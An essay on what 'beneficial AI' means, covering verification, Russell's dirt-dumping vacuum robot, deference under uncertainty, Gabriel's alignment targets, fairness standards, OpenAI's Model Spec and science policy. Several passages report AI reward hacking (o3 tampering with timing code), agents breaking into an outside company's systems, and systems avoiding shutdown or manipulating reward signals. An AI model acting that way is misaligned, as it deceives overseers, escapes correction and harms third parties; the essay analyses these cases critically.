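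The two men seem to have agreed more than they thought. In the same comments, Samuel endorsed Wiener's earlier remark that machines are dangerous because they are a "material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they have a will of their own. An order to make as many bottles as possible seems a good example of such a shortcoming.

### Techniques without a purpose of their own

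In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener later defined a learning system as one that adjusts itself to perform better by some criterion of merit. He gave Samuel's checkers program as an example, where the criterion is winning. The definition leaves open who chooses the criterion and whether it's a good one, as does most AI research.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which grew out of that year's Puerto Rico conference, criticised the field of AI for having focused largely on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". It recommended more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial, which it summarised as making them do what we want them to do. More than 11,000 people signed it, including Horvitz and Selman, the three co-founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the head of Facebook's AI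 laboratory.

A route-finding program is neutral in that it works the same way whatever the journey is for. It takes a map, two places and a number for each road, such as its length, and finds the route with the lowest total. If a driver wants to arrive quickly but enters distances, the program will send her through the town centre at rush hour when that is the shortest route. Researchers have put most of their effort into finding the best route for a given set of numbers, and much less into whether those numbers measure the right thing.

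AI techniques are largely neutral, but not all to the same degree. Face recognition, for example, is better suited to surveillance than to weather forecasting. Even where the algorithms are neutral, the field isn't, because it rewards performance as heavily as Birhane and colleagues found.

The many signatures show that the concern had become respectable, but signing was easy because the letter asked nobody to stop anything. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a companion paper by Stuart Russell, the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark, asked for more. It set out the research that the letter recommended and described AI researchers as having a duty to ensure that AI's future impact is beneficial. Ensuring this is a lot to ask of people with so little control over what others do with their work. The paper is more useful in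 explaining why even a mathematical proof doesn't make a system beneficial.

### What a proof can guarantee

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system meets its formal requirements, which is called verification. The system can still have effects that nobody wanted, because the requirements may describe the wrong system. Russell and colleagues therefore distinguished verification from validity, which means that a system that meets its requirements has no such effects.

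A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Suppose a driverless car travels at 20 metres per second, about 72 kilometres an hour, and can see 100 metres ahead. Its designers assume that the brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second (φ), and want to prove that it will never hit a stationary object in its lane (ψ). Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needs 400/16, or 25 metres. Even with some allowance for reaction time, it can stop well within the distance it can see.

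The car can still do harm if φ is false. On ice, the brakes might slow it by only 1 metre per second every second, so it would need 400/2, or 200 metres, to stop, which is twice as far as it can see. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to icy roads.

The car can also do harm while satisfying ψ, the requirement that it hit nothing. It might stop dead on a motorway because of an empty plastic bag, and a lorry might then run into the back of it. Russell and colleagues noted that a false assumption can also make a requirement harmful. If the designers had assumed that other drivers always keep a safe distance, they would have expected stopping for the bag to be only a nuisance, but it would be dangerous whenever someone was following too closely.

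To conclude from the theorem that the car is beneficial, the designers therefore need to know that φ holds on the roads where it will drive and that behaviour satisfying ψ is good for people. They can gather evidence for φ by measuring roads and brakes, but they can't straightforwardly prove that ψ leads to good results, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" and people disagree about what it means.

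Giving an AI system more requirements helps only up to a point. Russell and colleagues thought that a system required to follow the entire body of law literally would work very badly. Legislators write for human readers, who interpret a law flexibly and already share most of the values behind it.

Proofs are still worth having where the requirement is easy to state, such as avoiding crashes, which almost everyone wants. Russell and colleagues gave the example of seL4, an operating system core that its developers checked mathematically to give a strong guarantee against crashes.

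### The robot that collects the same dirt

Russell and colleagues used a robot vacuum cleaner to show how a requirement can be wrong. The robot is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its container. The best way to follow this instruction is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over.

Suppose the floor has 100 grams of dirt, no new dirt arrives, and the robot runs for eight hours. The designers give it one point for every gram it collects. The robot can clear the floor in ten minutes at a steady rate, and it takes two minutes to dump a full container.

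A robot that cleans the floor once earns 100 points. The floor is spotless after ten minutes and stays that way, so it averages about 1 gram of dirt over eight hours. A robot that keeps dumping and collecting dirt can complete a round every twelve minutes, which earns it 4,000 points for forty rounds in the same eight hours. The floor is clean only briefly in each round and averages about 50 grams of dirt.

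| Robot | Time to clear the floor | Points earned | Average dirt on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans once, weak motor | 20 minutes | 100 | about 2 g |
| Cleans once, better motor | 10 minutes | 100 | about 1 g |
| Dumps and collects, better motor | 10 minutes | 4,000 | about 50 g |
| Dumps and collects, best motor | 5 minutes | 6,880 | about 50 g |

The dumping robot does forty times better on the designers' measure than the robot that cleans once with the same motor, but about fifty times worse on the owner's measure.

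In the top rows of the table, the more capable robots are also more beneficial. A better motor halves the average amount of dirt, and engineers who tested only these robots would have no reason to suspect the points system. But once a robot is good enough at searching through possible plans to discover dumping, a better motor earns it more points without making the floor any cleaner. Good results from weak systems are therefore poor evidence that a goal is safe to give to a strong one.

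A more capable robot can choose from more plans, so the highest score it can reach either rises or stays the same. But the value of its chosen plan to its owner can fall, unless the plan that scores highest is also the one that is most valuable to the owner.

The obvious fix is to reward a clean floor instead of collected dirt. This removes the incentive to dump dirt, but the robot must now measure cleanliness. If it uses a camera, it could earn the reward by covering the lens. Russell and colleagues expected very capable systems to try to manipulate or take control of their own reward signals, and compared this to Goodhart's law.

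A real owner would see the dumping robot's mess and switch it off before eight hours had passed. The example is dangerous only in combination with Wiener's point about delay, when the results are hard to see or the damage is done before anyone looks. Russell and colleagues added that a system choosing the best actions for a task will tend to avoid being switched off, because a robot can't collect dirt while it is off. Designers might have to take care to build a system that lets people switch it off.

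### Russell's change to the goal

Russell came to think that the vacuum cleaner's problem lay in how AI researchers define intelligence. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) called this definition the "standard model", in which a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. People define the objectives, and the machine works out how to achieve them. The model has been very successful at chess and Go, where the rules define exactly what counts as winning. Russell thought there was very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly in the real world.

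He also answered Samuel's objection, because in his account the machine never invents a purpose of its own. A highly competent machine with an imperfect description of what people want is enough for a catastrophe.

His alternative is to build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. This approach is part of alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend or value.

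Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw away a pile of old papers. It estimates an 80% chance that they are rubbish and clearing them would be worth 10 units to the owner, and a 20% chance that she needs them and would suffer a loss of 20. Throwing them out has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot first shows her the papers, and she always decides correctly, it clears them only when they are rubbish. This has an expected value of 0.8 × 10, or 8, so the robot does best by leaving the decision to her.

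Even if the owner makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, asking her is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 4, or 6.8, so asking is still better than going ahead without her.

A serious objection is that the robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. Suppose it has watched its owner throw out piles of old post for a year and is now 99% sure that the papers are rubbish. Going ahead is then worth 9.7, while asking her is worth only about 8.9 if she errs 10% of the time, so the robot will go ahead. If its confidence is justified, this is what she would want. But if it has misunderstood her habits and the pile contains her mother's will, it will still go ahead without asking, even though this is when she most needs to stop it.

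The robot can't avoid this just by watching her for longer. People forget things, act on impulse and say what they don't mean, so the robot needs a theory of how their actions relate to their preferences. If that theory is wrong, more observation can make the robot more confident in a false conclusion. As in the driverless car example, Russell's guarantee of deference depends on an assumption φ, in this case about human beings. A robot that starts out uncertain about her preferences is still better than one that is certain, because it initially has a reason to ask.

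### The case for capability

People who work on capability have a good answer to much of this, which is that most of the benefits people hope for from AI require more capability. A system designed to help patients can't cure them if it is incompetent. Russell agrees that the potential benefits are large. He estimated that general-purpose AI could give everyone on Earth a living standard that people in a rich country would call respectable, and put the present value of the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion. Phasing in the technology over ten years would reduce that to $9.4 quadrillion, a loss of more than $4 quadrillion, although the calculation assumes no political or economic obstacles.

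Some of the benefits have already arrived. In November 2026, AFP reported that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives people another day to prepare. Two months earlier, Insilico Medicine had dosed the first patient in a late-stage trial of a lung-scarring drug it had found with AI. Mathematicians have also obtained proofs of famous conjectures from AI systems that were not designed for any particular social purpose.

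More capable systems may also be less likely to misunderstand people. Wiener's machines followed instructions literally because they had no information about what bottles were for. A modern AI model that has learned from a great deal of human writing can explain that someone who asks for a clean floor doesn't want the same dirt collected forty times. In 2019, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar argument against Russell, doubting that a machine could have general intelligence without the common sense, values and social judgment that would keep it from such mistakes.

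There is good evidence that newer systems are better at giving people what they asked for. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for one of its models. Freelance clients rarely state everything they want, so a system probably couldn't improve this much without also getting better at working out what they mean.

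The gains in forecasting, medicine and mathematics are also real, but in each case somebody can check the result against a fairly clear standard. Forecasters can compare a hurricane's predicted path with its actual path three days later, doctors can see whether patients in a drug trial recover, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) quotes Ulric Neisser, who wrote in 1963 that computers' lack of human motivation does not matter in technical work, where success is fairly simple to define. He thought it would matter a great deal if people used computers to make social decisions. Capability research seems likely to be beneficial almost by default in the many technical cases.

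One weakness of the argument from understanding is that a system can represent what people want without acting on it. In June 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that recent models sometimes cheated on its tests. In one test, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but it tampered with the code that timed the program. When the researchers asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this, it answered no every time. O3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of attempts at a broader set. METR thought one possible reason was that o3 could usually see the scoring code in the research tasks.

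A more serious case followed in July 2026, when a large number of agents in a cybersecurity test broke into an outside company's systems. METR investigated and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Motives are hard to establish from an agent's records, and one incident doesn't show how often agents do this. But the break-in is hard to attribute to a lack of ability, since weaker agents would not have got in, just as a weaker vacuum cleaner would not have discovered dumping.

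Mitchell could reply, perhaps rightly, that agents with good social judgment would not have done this, and that these ones were not intelligent enough in her sense. But the companies that build such agents measure them mostly on tasks, and an agent can excel at tasks long before it has the judgment she describes. Better understanding does help, because people can now state a purpose in ordinary language instead of a points system. Whether the system then pursues that purpose depends on what its training rewarded, so researchers have to work on that as well as on capability. Even a system that always did what its users intended would help some of them commit fraud.

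## What "beneficial" means and who decides

Suppose a landlord asks an AI system for letters that will frighten elderly tenants into leaving, so that he can charge new tenants more. The system writes exactly the letters he wants, and the tenants lose their homes. A system can be aligned with its user and still harm other people, so "beneficial" has to mean something more than "aligned".

A beneficial system also differs from a safe one, meaning one that is unlikely to cause serious harm. A medical chatbot that answers every question by telling people to see a doctor would be fairly safe but would hardly help anyone. The philosopher Iason Gabriel likewise pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that AI could be safe and reliable but still far from what is best. A system can also be beneficial without being safe. A driving system that killed 100 people a year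 and prevented 1,000 other deaths would do good on balance, though few people would call it safe.

A robust system keeps working as intended when conditions change, but it can still be harmful. A program that finds people with gambling problems and sends each of them a tempting offer would do more harm if it worked equally well in every country. A hurricane model that is wrong about unusual storms isn't very robust, but it can be beneficial if forecasters know when to doubt it. Still, it makes sense to want both qualities. When the Future of Life Institute invited research proposals in 2017, it asked for AI that was both beneficial and robust, which Conn explained as meaning that the benefits are "somewhat guaranteed".

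### What an aligned system follows

"Aligned" can mean several things. Gabriel distinguished six things a system might follow, and they can lead to different actions. Suppose a man who has lost half his rent money at the races tells his AI assistant to bet the other half on a horse, but gets the horse's name slightly wrong.

| What the assistant follows | What it does |
|---|---|
| His instruction | Bets on the horse he named |
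| His intention | Notices the slip and bets on the horse he meant |
| The preferences his behaviour reveals | Bets every Saturday, because he always does |
| The preferences he would have if rational and informed | Doesn't bet, if knowing the odds would put him off |
| His interests | Keeps the rent money safe, whatever he would prefer |
| Moral values | Also considers what he owes the children who live with him |

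Gabriel found problems with each of these. People often want things that harm them, and some want to hurt others. People who have had few opportunities may ask for little because they have learned to expect little, so a system that satisfied their preferences would help keep them poor. People who are better informed can still want to hurt others. And stealing can be in a person's interest but still be wrong.

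In the landlord's case, the system could follow any of the first five and still write the letters, because he is well informed and would profit from them. Only moral values reliably protect the tenants. But that raises the question of whose values the system should follow, and what those values imply when some people gain and others lose.

### The argument over the first Asilomar principle

The same difficulty came up over the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements that AI researchers and others adopted at a conference in 2017. According to the first, the goal of AI research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Conn asked several experts about this principle, and they all broadly agreed with it but disagreed about the wording.

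Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, thought it important to have a positive goal because people can misuse AI. But he objected that the principle doesn't define "beneficial", which means different things to different people, and that benefiting everybody is rarely possible. John Havens, who ran an ethics programme at the engineers' association IEEE, said he loved the word because it raises these issues. He thought people tend to assume that anything intelligent must be good, and that "beneficial" makes them ask who benefits and what they are putting first.

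Lin and Havens agreed that somebody has to define "beneficial". Havens was right that an undefined word can start a useful discussion, but only if people answer his questions. A laboratory can easily put "beneficial" in its mission statement and never ask them. Lin's point that few things benefit everybody is the more serious difficulty, because a longer definition won't remove it. If nearly every project has losers, a definition has to specify when the losses are acceptable.

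Susan Craw, an AI researcher at Robert Gordon University, suggested aiming for beneficial research instead of beneficial intelligence because she thought it was better defined. Researchers have more control over their research than over the systems others later build from it. But the optimisation theorem discussed earlier is also research, and because it might help either doctors or bombers, it is no easier to say whether it is beneficial.

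### Four standards of benefit

People who disagree about whether an AI project is beneficial often agree about its effects and disagree about how to judge them. Four standards cover much of this disagreement:

- Greatest total benefit: choose the project with the largest sum of gains minus losses.
- No one worse off: reject any project that leaves some people worse off than they would be without it.
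- Priority to the worst off: choose the project under which the people with the least end up with the most.
- Respect for rights or consent: reject any project that violates people's rights or imposes serious costs on them without their agreement.

Suppose a health service can afford one of two AI projects. Project A gives the city hospital an excellent diagnostic system, funded partly by cutting hours at rural clinics. Project B gives every clinic a simpler system. The table shows each project's effect on three groups of patients, measured in a common unit of health.

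| Project | City patients | Suburban patients | Rural patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +1 | −2 | 9 |
| B | +3 | +3 | +2 | 8 |

Project A has the greater total benefit, by 9 to 8, but only Project B makes no group worse off. If each group starts with 10 units of health, the worst-off group ends with 8 under A and 12 under B, so giving priority to the worst off also favours B.

The table doesn't show whether A or B violates anyone's rights. A would violate rural patients' rights if they are legally entitled to the clinic hours, but it might not if they agreed to the cut in return for a free bus to the city. B could also violate patients' rights, even though everyone gains from it, if its developers trained the system on patients' records without permission.

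The other verdicts also depend on facts the table leaves out. If city patients started with 5 units, suburban patients with 20 and rural patients with 30, the worst-off group would end up with 15 under A and 8 under B, so giving priority to the worst off would mean choosing A. The number of people in each group matters too. If the figures are averages per person and there are twice as many rural patients as patients in each other group, A's total falls to 7 and B's rises to 10. B has the larger total whenever the rural group is more than a quarter larger than each of the others.

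Compensation could change the result again. If city patients could transfer 4 units to rural patients and 2 to suburban ones, A would give the three groups +4, +3 and +2. City patients would then be better off than under B, and nobody would be worse off. Some economists count a project as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. But rural patients who don't get the money would still be worse off, and money can't always make up for a missed diagnosis.

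### Arguments for and against the standards

The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing principles for society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it, would protect the worst off because they might be among them. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would instead try to raise average wellbeing, as *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) recounts. Someone with an equal chance of being in each of the three groups could expect to gain 3 units from A and about 2.7 from B, so Harsanyi's reasoning favours A. Rawls's reasoning favours B if the groups start out equally well off. The two disagreed mainly about how much risk it is reasonable to take with one's whole life. Here, an extra expected gain of about 0.3 units seems a poor reason to risk losing 2.

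Maximising total benefit appeals to scientists because it turns a moral question into a calculation. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared its main weakness to a familiar problem in machine learning. If 95% of the training examples belong to one category, a system can score well while getting most of the others wrong. Similarly, a project that maximises total benefit can serve the majority well while serving everyone else badly. Bondi and colleagues also rejected the weaker test of whether a project merely improves on the present, because a net improvement can hide serious harm to a few people.

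Gabriel noticed that reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, might favour this standard. The system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time, which is very like maximising a total. A right is harder to build in, because it rules out certain actions however much reward they would bring. Researchers who plan to build the system now and choose its values later may therefore be making part of that choice as they build it.

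Doctors sometimes choose not to maximize total benefit. According to *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021), hospitals commonly give organ transplants to sicker patients first, even though overall outcomes might be better if less sick patients received them earlier. But giving strict priority to the worst off can go too far, because it would mean choosing a tiny gain for the sickest patient over a cure for a thousand others who are slightly less ill.

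Prioritarianism is a milder version. It gives a benefit more weight the worse off the recipient is, but large enough gains to others can still outweigh it. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) gives the objection that small gains to many comfortable people can add up to more than a large gain to one person in need. One way to give the worse off extra weight is to add up the square roots of people's final levels instead of the levels themselves. By this method, B narrowly wins if every group starts with 10 units, but A narrowly wins if every group starts with 20, because losing 2 units matters less when people have more.

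The requirement that nobody be worse off would rule out a great deal. A translation program that helps millions of travellers, for example, probably takes work away from some translators. The standard also takes the present as its starting point, so people who profit from an injustice could object to any project that ended it.

Rights protect people from being sacrificed for a greater total benefit, but they can conflict with large benefits, and people disagree about which rights there are. Bondi and colleagues gave the example of contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had large potential benefits for public health but threatened privacy. If the standard is instead that everyone must consent, one person can block a project that would help millions.

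None of these standards seems good enough alone. A reasonable way to combine them is to rule out projects that violate basic rights, then compare the benefits of the rest, giving extra weight to people who are badly off. Somebody still has to decide which rights count and how much extra weight to give.

### Who should choose the standard

AI researchers know the most about what a system can do, but this doesn't make them experts on how much a city patient's gain should count against a rural patient's loss. Companies can put a standard into practice, but they also profit from the result. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) stresses how much developers' early design choices matter.

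Governments have a better claim, at least if people can vote them out, and they can make companies comply. Gabriel accepted that systems should often follow the principles of justice of the society that uses them. Americans, for example, have criticised programs that recommend whether to grant parole, because the programs depart from American ideas of fairness. But he denied that governing a territory is enough to give someone the right to decide how people use AI there, since some governments are oppressive. AI may also be too international for each country to have its own version.

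Gabriel himself thought the task was to find principles that people with different values could accept, each for their own reasons, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Building one doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it. He considered three ways of finding principles that people could share.

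One is to look for existing agreement, and human rights are his best example. A religious believer may support them because human life is sacred, and an atheist because they prevent suffering, but both can agree that a system should not help anyone torture prisoners. People agree more widely on what nobody may do to a person than on what people are owed, such as health care. Relying on this agreement would therefore rule out some projects without choosing between A and B.

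Agreement can also be superficial. Gabriel cited a review of 84 documents on AI ethics by Jobin and colleagues. They found that the documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on what these meant. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or Central and South America.

Another way to choose principles for AI is to use Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel thought people behind it would want AI to be safe and to leave room for human control, and might insist that it do most for the least well off. A strong, global version of that last principle would mean that AI isn't properly aligned until it benefits the world's poorest people. Harsanyi's objection shows that even this method doesn't lead everyone to the same principle.

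The last way is to combine people's views by voting or some other rule. In the health service example, city patients would vote for A, but suburban and rural patients would vote for B, so B would win. However, a majority would also prefer a third project that gives the groups +2, +2 and −10 over doing nothing, although it does more harm than good in total and is very bad for rural patients. Theorems in social choice theory, the study of rules for combining individual rankings into a collective one, also show that no such rule can satisfy a few mild-looking conditions at once.

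Gabriel argues convincingly that nobody should impose a complete moral theory, but his proposal works best for broad limits. People who accept the same limits can still disagree about specifics such as clinic hours, and somebody still has to run the process and decide who takes part.

### Asking the people affected

Bondi and colleagues argued that no short set of rules can settle whether a project does social good, and that the communities it affects should decide. They measured good by capabilities, the philosophical term for what people are actually able to do and be. For example, a legal right to see a doctor gives someone little ability to see one if the nearest clinic has closed. A program that answers questions about photographs can increase a blind person's capabilities by describing what is in front of them.

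In this approach, researchers first work with partners such as charities to identify every group a project would affect, and try to include at least one member of each on an advisory panel. Before anyone chooses a technique, the panel discusses what people want to be able to do. Its members stay involved while the researchers design and test the system, and they can end the project. Some of the team behind the approach had helped run workshops on AI and tuberculosis in Mumbai, where health officials, charities and other experts identified needs that the researchers say they would often have missed on their own.

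The panel would have helped in the health service example. Rural patients know what losing an evening clinic costs them, whereas the health service might have recorded the loss as −2 because it counted appointments but not lost wages.

But representation is difficult. One rural patient can't speak for all rural patients, and people with the time to attend meetings may differ from those who work two jobs. Bondi and colleagues admitted that it remains hard to assemble such panels and to know what to do when members disagree. They warned against simple majority votes, using the example of a community that votes to put a polluting factory beside a few residents. They preferred moderated discussion, in the hope of finding decisions that everyone could reasonably accept, though sometimes there won't be any.

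Involving participants is also expensive. Researchers have to pay them and keep working with them for years, or they may be taking people's knowledge and giving little back. This could use up much of a small laboratory's grant. A cheaper method is to model people's judgments. In one food-rescue programme, researchers collected preferences about which food pantries should receive donations, then used simulated voters to make each decision. This requires fewer meetings, but if people's circumstances change, the simulated votes may still reflect their old views.

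The approach seems best suited to a system for one hospital or city. It is much harder to apply to general-purpose models, which affect too many people for a panel to represent. Developers of such a model can consult a sample of the public about its defaults and let communities decide on particular uses.

### The five values in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has written a detailed answer for its own models. The Model Spec is its public description of how it wants them to behave, and in October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them roughly as follows:

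- Faithfulness to human intent: understand what matters to people and help them pursue it. OpenAI calls this the foundation.
- Harm minimisation: keep within firm safety limits and take account of foreseeable consequences.
- Honesty and transparency: be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of.
- Human agency: strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
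- Care: attend to the circumstances of those affected, follow relevant social and professional norms, and do reliable work.

OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what both allow. A model can be faithful to a user without obeying literally. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may assume that she still wants predictable hours, as she once said, but it should state the assumption so that she can correct it. In Gabriel's terms, this is mostly alignment with intentions. A model may also point out that a user might later regret an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what she would want on reflection as her decision.

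These values describe good behaviour by a model, which is different from good results for society. OpenAI drew this distinction in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), writing that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue on their own. If models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be judging moral questions for everyone. Gabriel's argument against imposing one doctrine supports OpenAI's position.

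This policy can harm third parties. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should help without asking for an ethical justification. If the business succeeds, some of its customers will probably die of smoking. The model should refuse to write the landlord's letters, at least where they would be illegal, because OpenAI's hard rules prohibit breaking the law. But it would presumably help him write a polite, lawful notice of a rent increase that had the same effect on his tenants.

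In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that few people would disagree with the five values, but that these values often conflict. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also regretted that OpenAI had removed a section on loving humanity when it retired its style guidance, since he didn't think loving humanity was a matter of style.

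The values don't settle the choice between A and B either. A model working for the health service could help plan either project. Harm minimisation and care give it reason to mention the rural patients' loss, but OpenAI's five headings include no threshold at which that loss would outweigh the city patients' gain. The values come closest to the standard of rights and consent, since they let users pursue their own aims within limits that protect others.

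OpenAI also decides what those limits are. It wrote in *Collective alignment* (2025) that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to difficult prompts, then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, but OpenAI selected the prompts, all the participants could read English, and they did not have to weigh one principle against another. Staff reviewed the suggested changes and adopted only some.

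Staff had some good reasons to be selective, such as the risk of mass manipulation, which a person ranking one answer might not consider. But the company was only consulting people, and it kept the decision for itself. Protecting the company from legal and reputational harm was also one of three goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier. This gives OpenAI more reason to avoid harming people who can sue or attract journalists than people who can't.

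OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec. The document is still more useful than a general promise to benefit humanity, because outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with it and object to particular rules.

### Whether the word rules anything out

A critic could say that "beneficial" is broad enough to justify any project. Almost any system benefits somebody, and its developers can usually find a standard by which it does good. Bondi and colleagues cited a similar complaint by the researcher Ben Green that "AI for social good" is vague enough to cover both police reform and predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen. Calling a project "beneficial" or "good" can also make people less likely to look for harm.

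This is largely true of the word "beneficial" on its own, but developers can turn it into a claim that might prove false. They would have to say in advance who should gain, who might lose, what they will measure, what they are comparing the project with, and what standard they want others to judge it by. Regulators already expect something like this of drug companies, which have to name a disease and show an effect on it rather than just promise to improve health.

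If a company calls its predictive policing system beneficial without saying what it means by that, nobody can test the claim. The company could instead predict that, within a year, burglaries in two districts will fall by 10% compared with similar districts, and that police stops of innocent people will not increase. It could also agree that residents can end the trial. If burglaries then fall by 12% but stops of innocent people double, the project has failed by the company's own test. The company may still argue that safer homes are worth the extra stops, but it has to make that argument to the people the police are stopping.

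Developers can still choose a standard that makes their project look good. Supporters of project A would choose total benefit. But if they have to publish the −2 along with the +10, rural patients can see the loss and argue for another standard. Publishing both figures doesn't produce agreement, but it makes "beneficial" much harder to use as an excuse. The reply is weakest for basic research such as the optimisation theorem, because nobody can list the winners and losers before the theorem has been used.

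## Can research be steered towards benefit?

If the goal of AI research were to benefit people, researchers would choose some different projects, judge them partly by their effects outside the laboratory, and leave some work undone. To do this, they would need to know roughly which research will help. The optimisation theorem shows how hard that can be to predict, and according to one long-standing view, the benefits of most good science are similarly hard to predict.

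### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote the classic defence of letting scientists choose their own problems, *The Republic of Science* (1962). He asked readers to imagine a group that has to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle quickly. Giving each helper a separate share of the pieces would be useless, because few of the pieces in each share would fit together. The helpers do much better if they all work on the same puzzle in sight of one another, so that each time someone adds a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. A supervisor who directed everyone would reduce the group to what one person could do.

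Polanyi thought scientists coordinate in this way by reading one another's published results. They judge each other's work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. He left out practical usefulness because he thought nobody could foresee it. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though Einstein had published it forty years earlier. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi concluded that trying to guide science towards public welfare was hopeless: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

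Polanyi also cited a case from 1945, when a government grants committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. He helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. Its recommendation of a strong school of analytical chemistry never reached him in Manchester, where he was a professor of chemistry. He took this as proof that a central authority can't improve on scientists' own choices, but one ineffective committee is weak evidence for such a general claim.

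The development of the atomic bomb was planned, even though Einstein certainly could not have foreseen it and the discovery of nuclear fission was unpredictable. In January 1945 thousands of scientists were working on a bomb in secret, and they succeeded less than seven years after fission was discovered. The bomb is therefore better evidence about what Einstein could predict than about what the people who built it could.

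Polanyi said he was setting aside the large amount of work done in industrial and government laboratories. Companies now build nearly all the leading AI systems, so his argument is a much better defence for the researcher who proved the optimisation theorem than for a company team with a product to launch. His jigsaw analogy also depends on everyone seeing the same puzzle. Companies that keep their methods secret are closer to the helpers who work alone with a share of the pieces.

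### Kitcher's informed citizens

Scientists rarely choose their problems alone, because somebody has to pay for the work. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, used the term "external elitism" for the usual arrangement, in which scientists set the agenda together with their "paymasters", according to an *American Scientist* review of his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). The term describes AI research rather well. Kitcher thought the agenda should instead reflect what citizens would want if they were well informed and took one another's needs seriously.

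He called this ideal "well-ordered science". Jamieson (2002) described the imaginary procedure in *Science's Social Responsibility*. Citizens with different preferences learn about the possibilities, listen to one another, and decide which problems matter most. Impartial experts estimate the chances of solving each problem. A disinterested arbitrator then draws up several research agendas, and the citizens vote on them. For example, they might care more about curing dementia than about improving hearing aids, but still fund the hearing aids first if the experts gave the dementia project a 1% chance of success.

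Kitcher meant this discussion to be hypothetical. Science is well ordered if its actual agenda matches the one the discussion would have produced. Larroulet Philippi (2019) argued in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* that nobody can know what that agenda would be. Philosophers still disagree about what people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would choose, even though Rawls gave those people only a short list of principles to choose from. Kitcher's deliberators have to produce a whole list of research projects, and they represent every human perspective, including those of people not yet born.

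Jamieson suspected Kitcher of reading his own opinions into what ideal citizens would decide. Kitcher expected that well-ordered science would not harm the worst off, but ideal citizens might well accept a barely noticeable loss to the worst off in return for enormous gains to everyone else. Jamieson also asked how the ideal would apply to privately funded research and multinational companies, the question that matters most for AI.

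These objections are serious if the ideal has to specify a complete research agenda, but it can be useful without doing so. Larroulet Philippi cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people can often recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection looks like. Most of the influential papers that Birhane and colleagues read never mention a societal need, and people can see that this is a problem without simulating a conversation among all of humanity. Funders can correct some of that neglect and still leave theorists free to follow their curiosity. Kitcher himself wanted to keep both practical and purely theoretical research.

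### Too early to know, too late to change

Even citizens who agree about what they want may find out too late how to get it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution cars would cause. Change becomes harder because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, people and institutions adapt to a technology, and some acquire an interest in keeping it.

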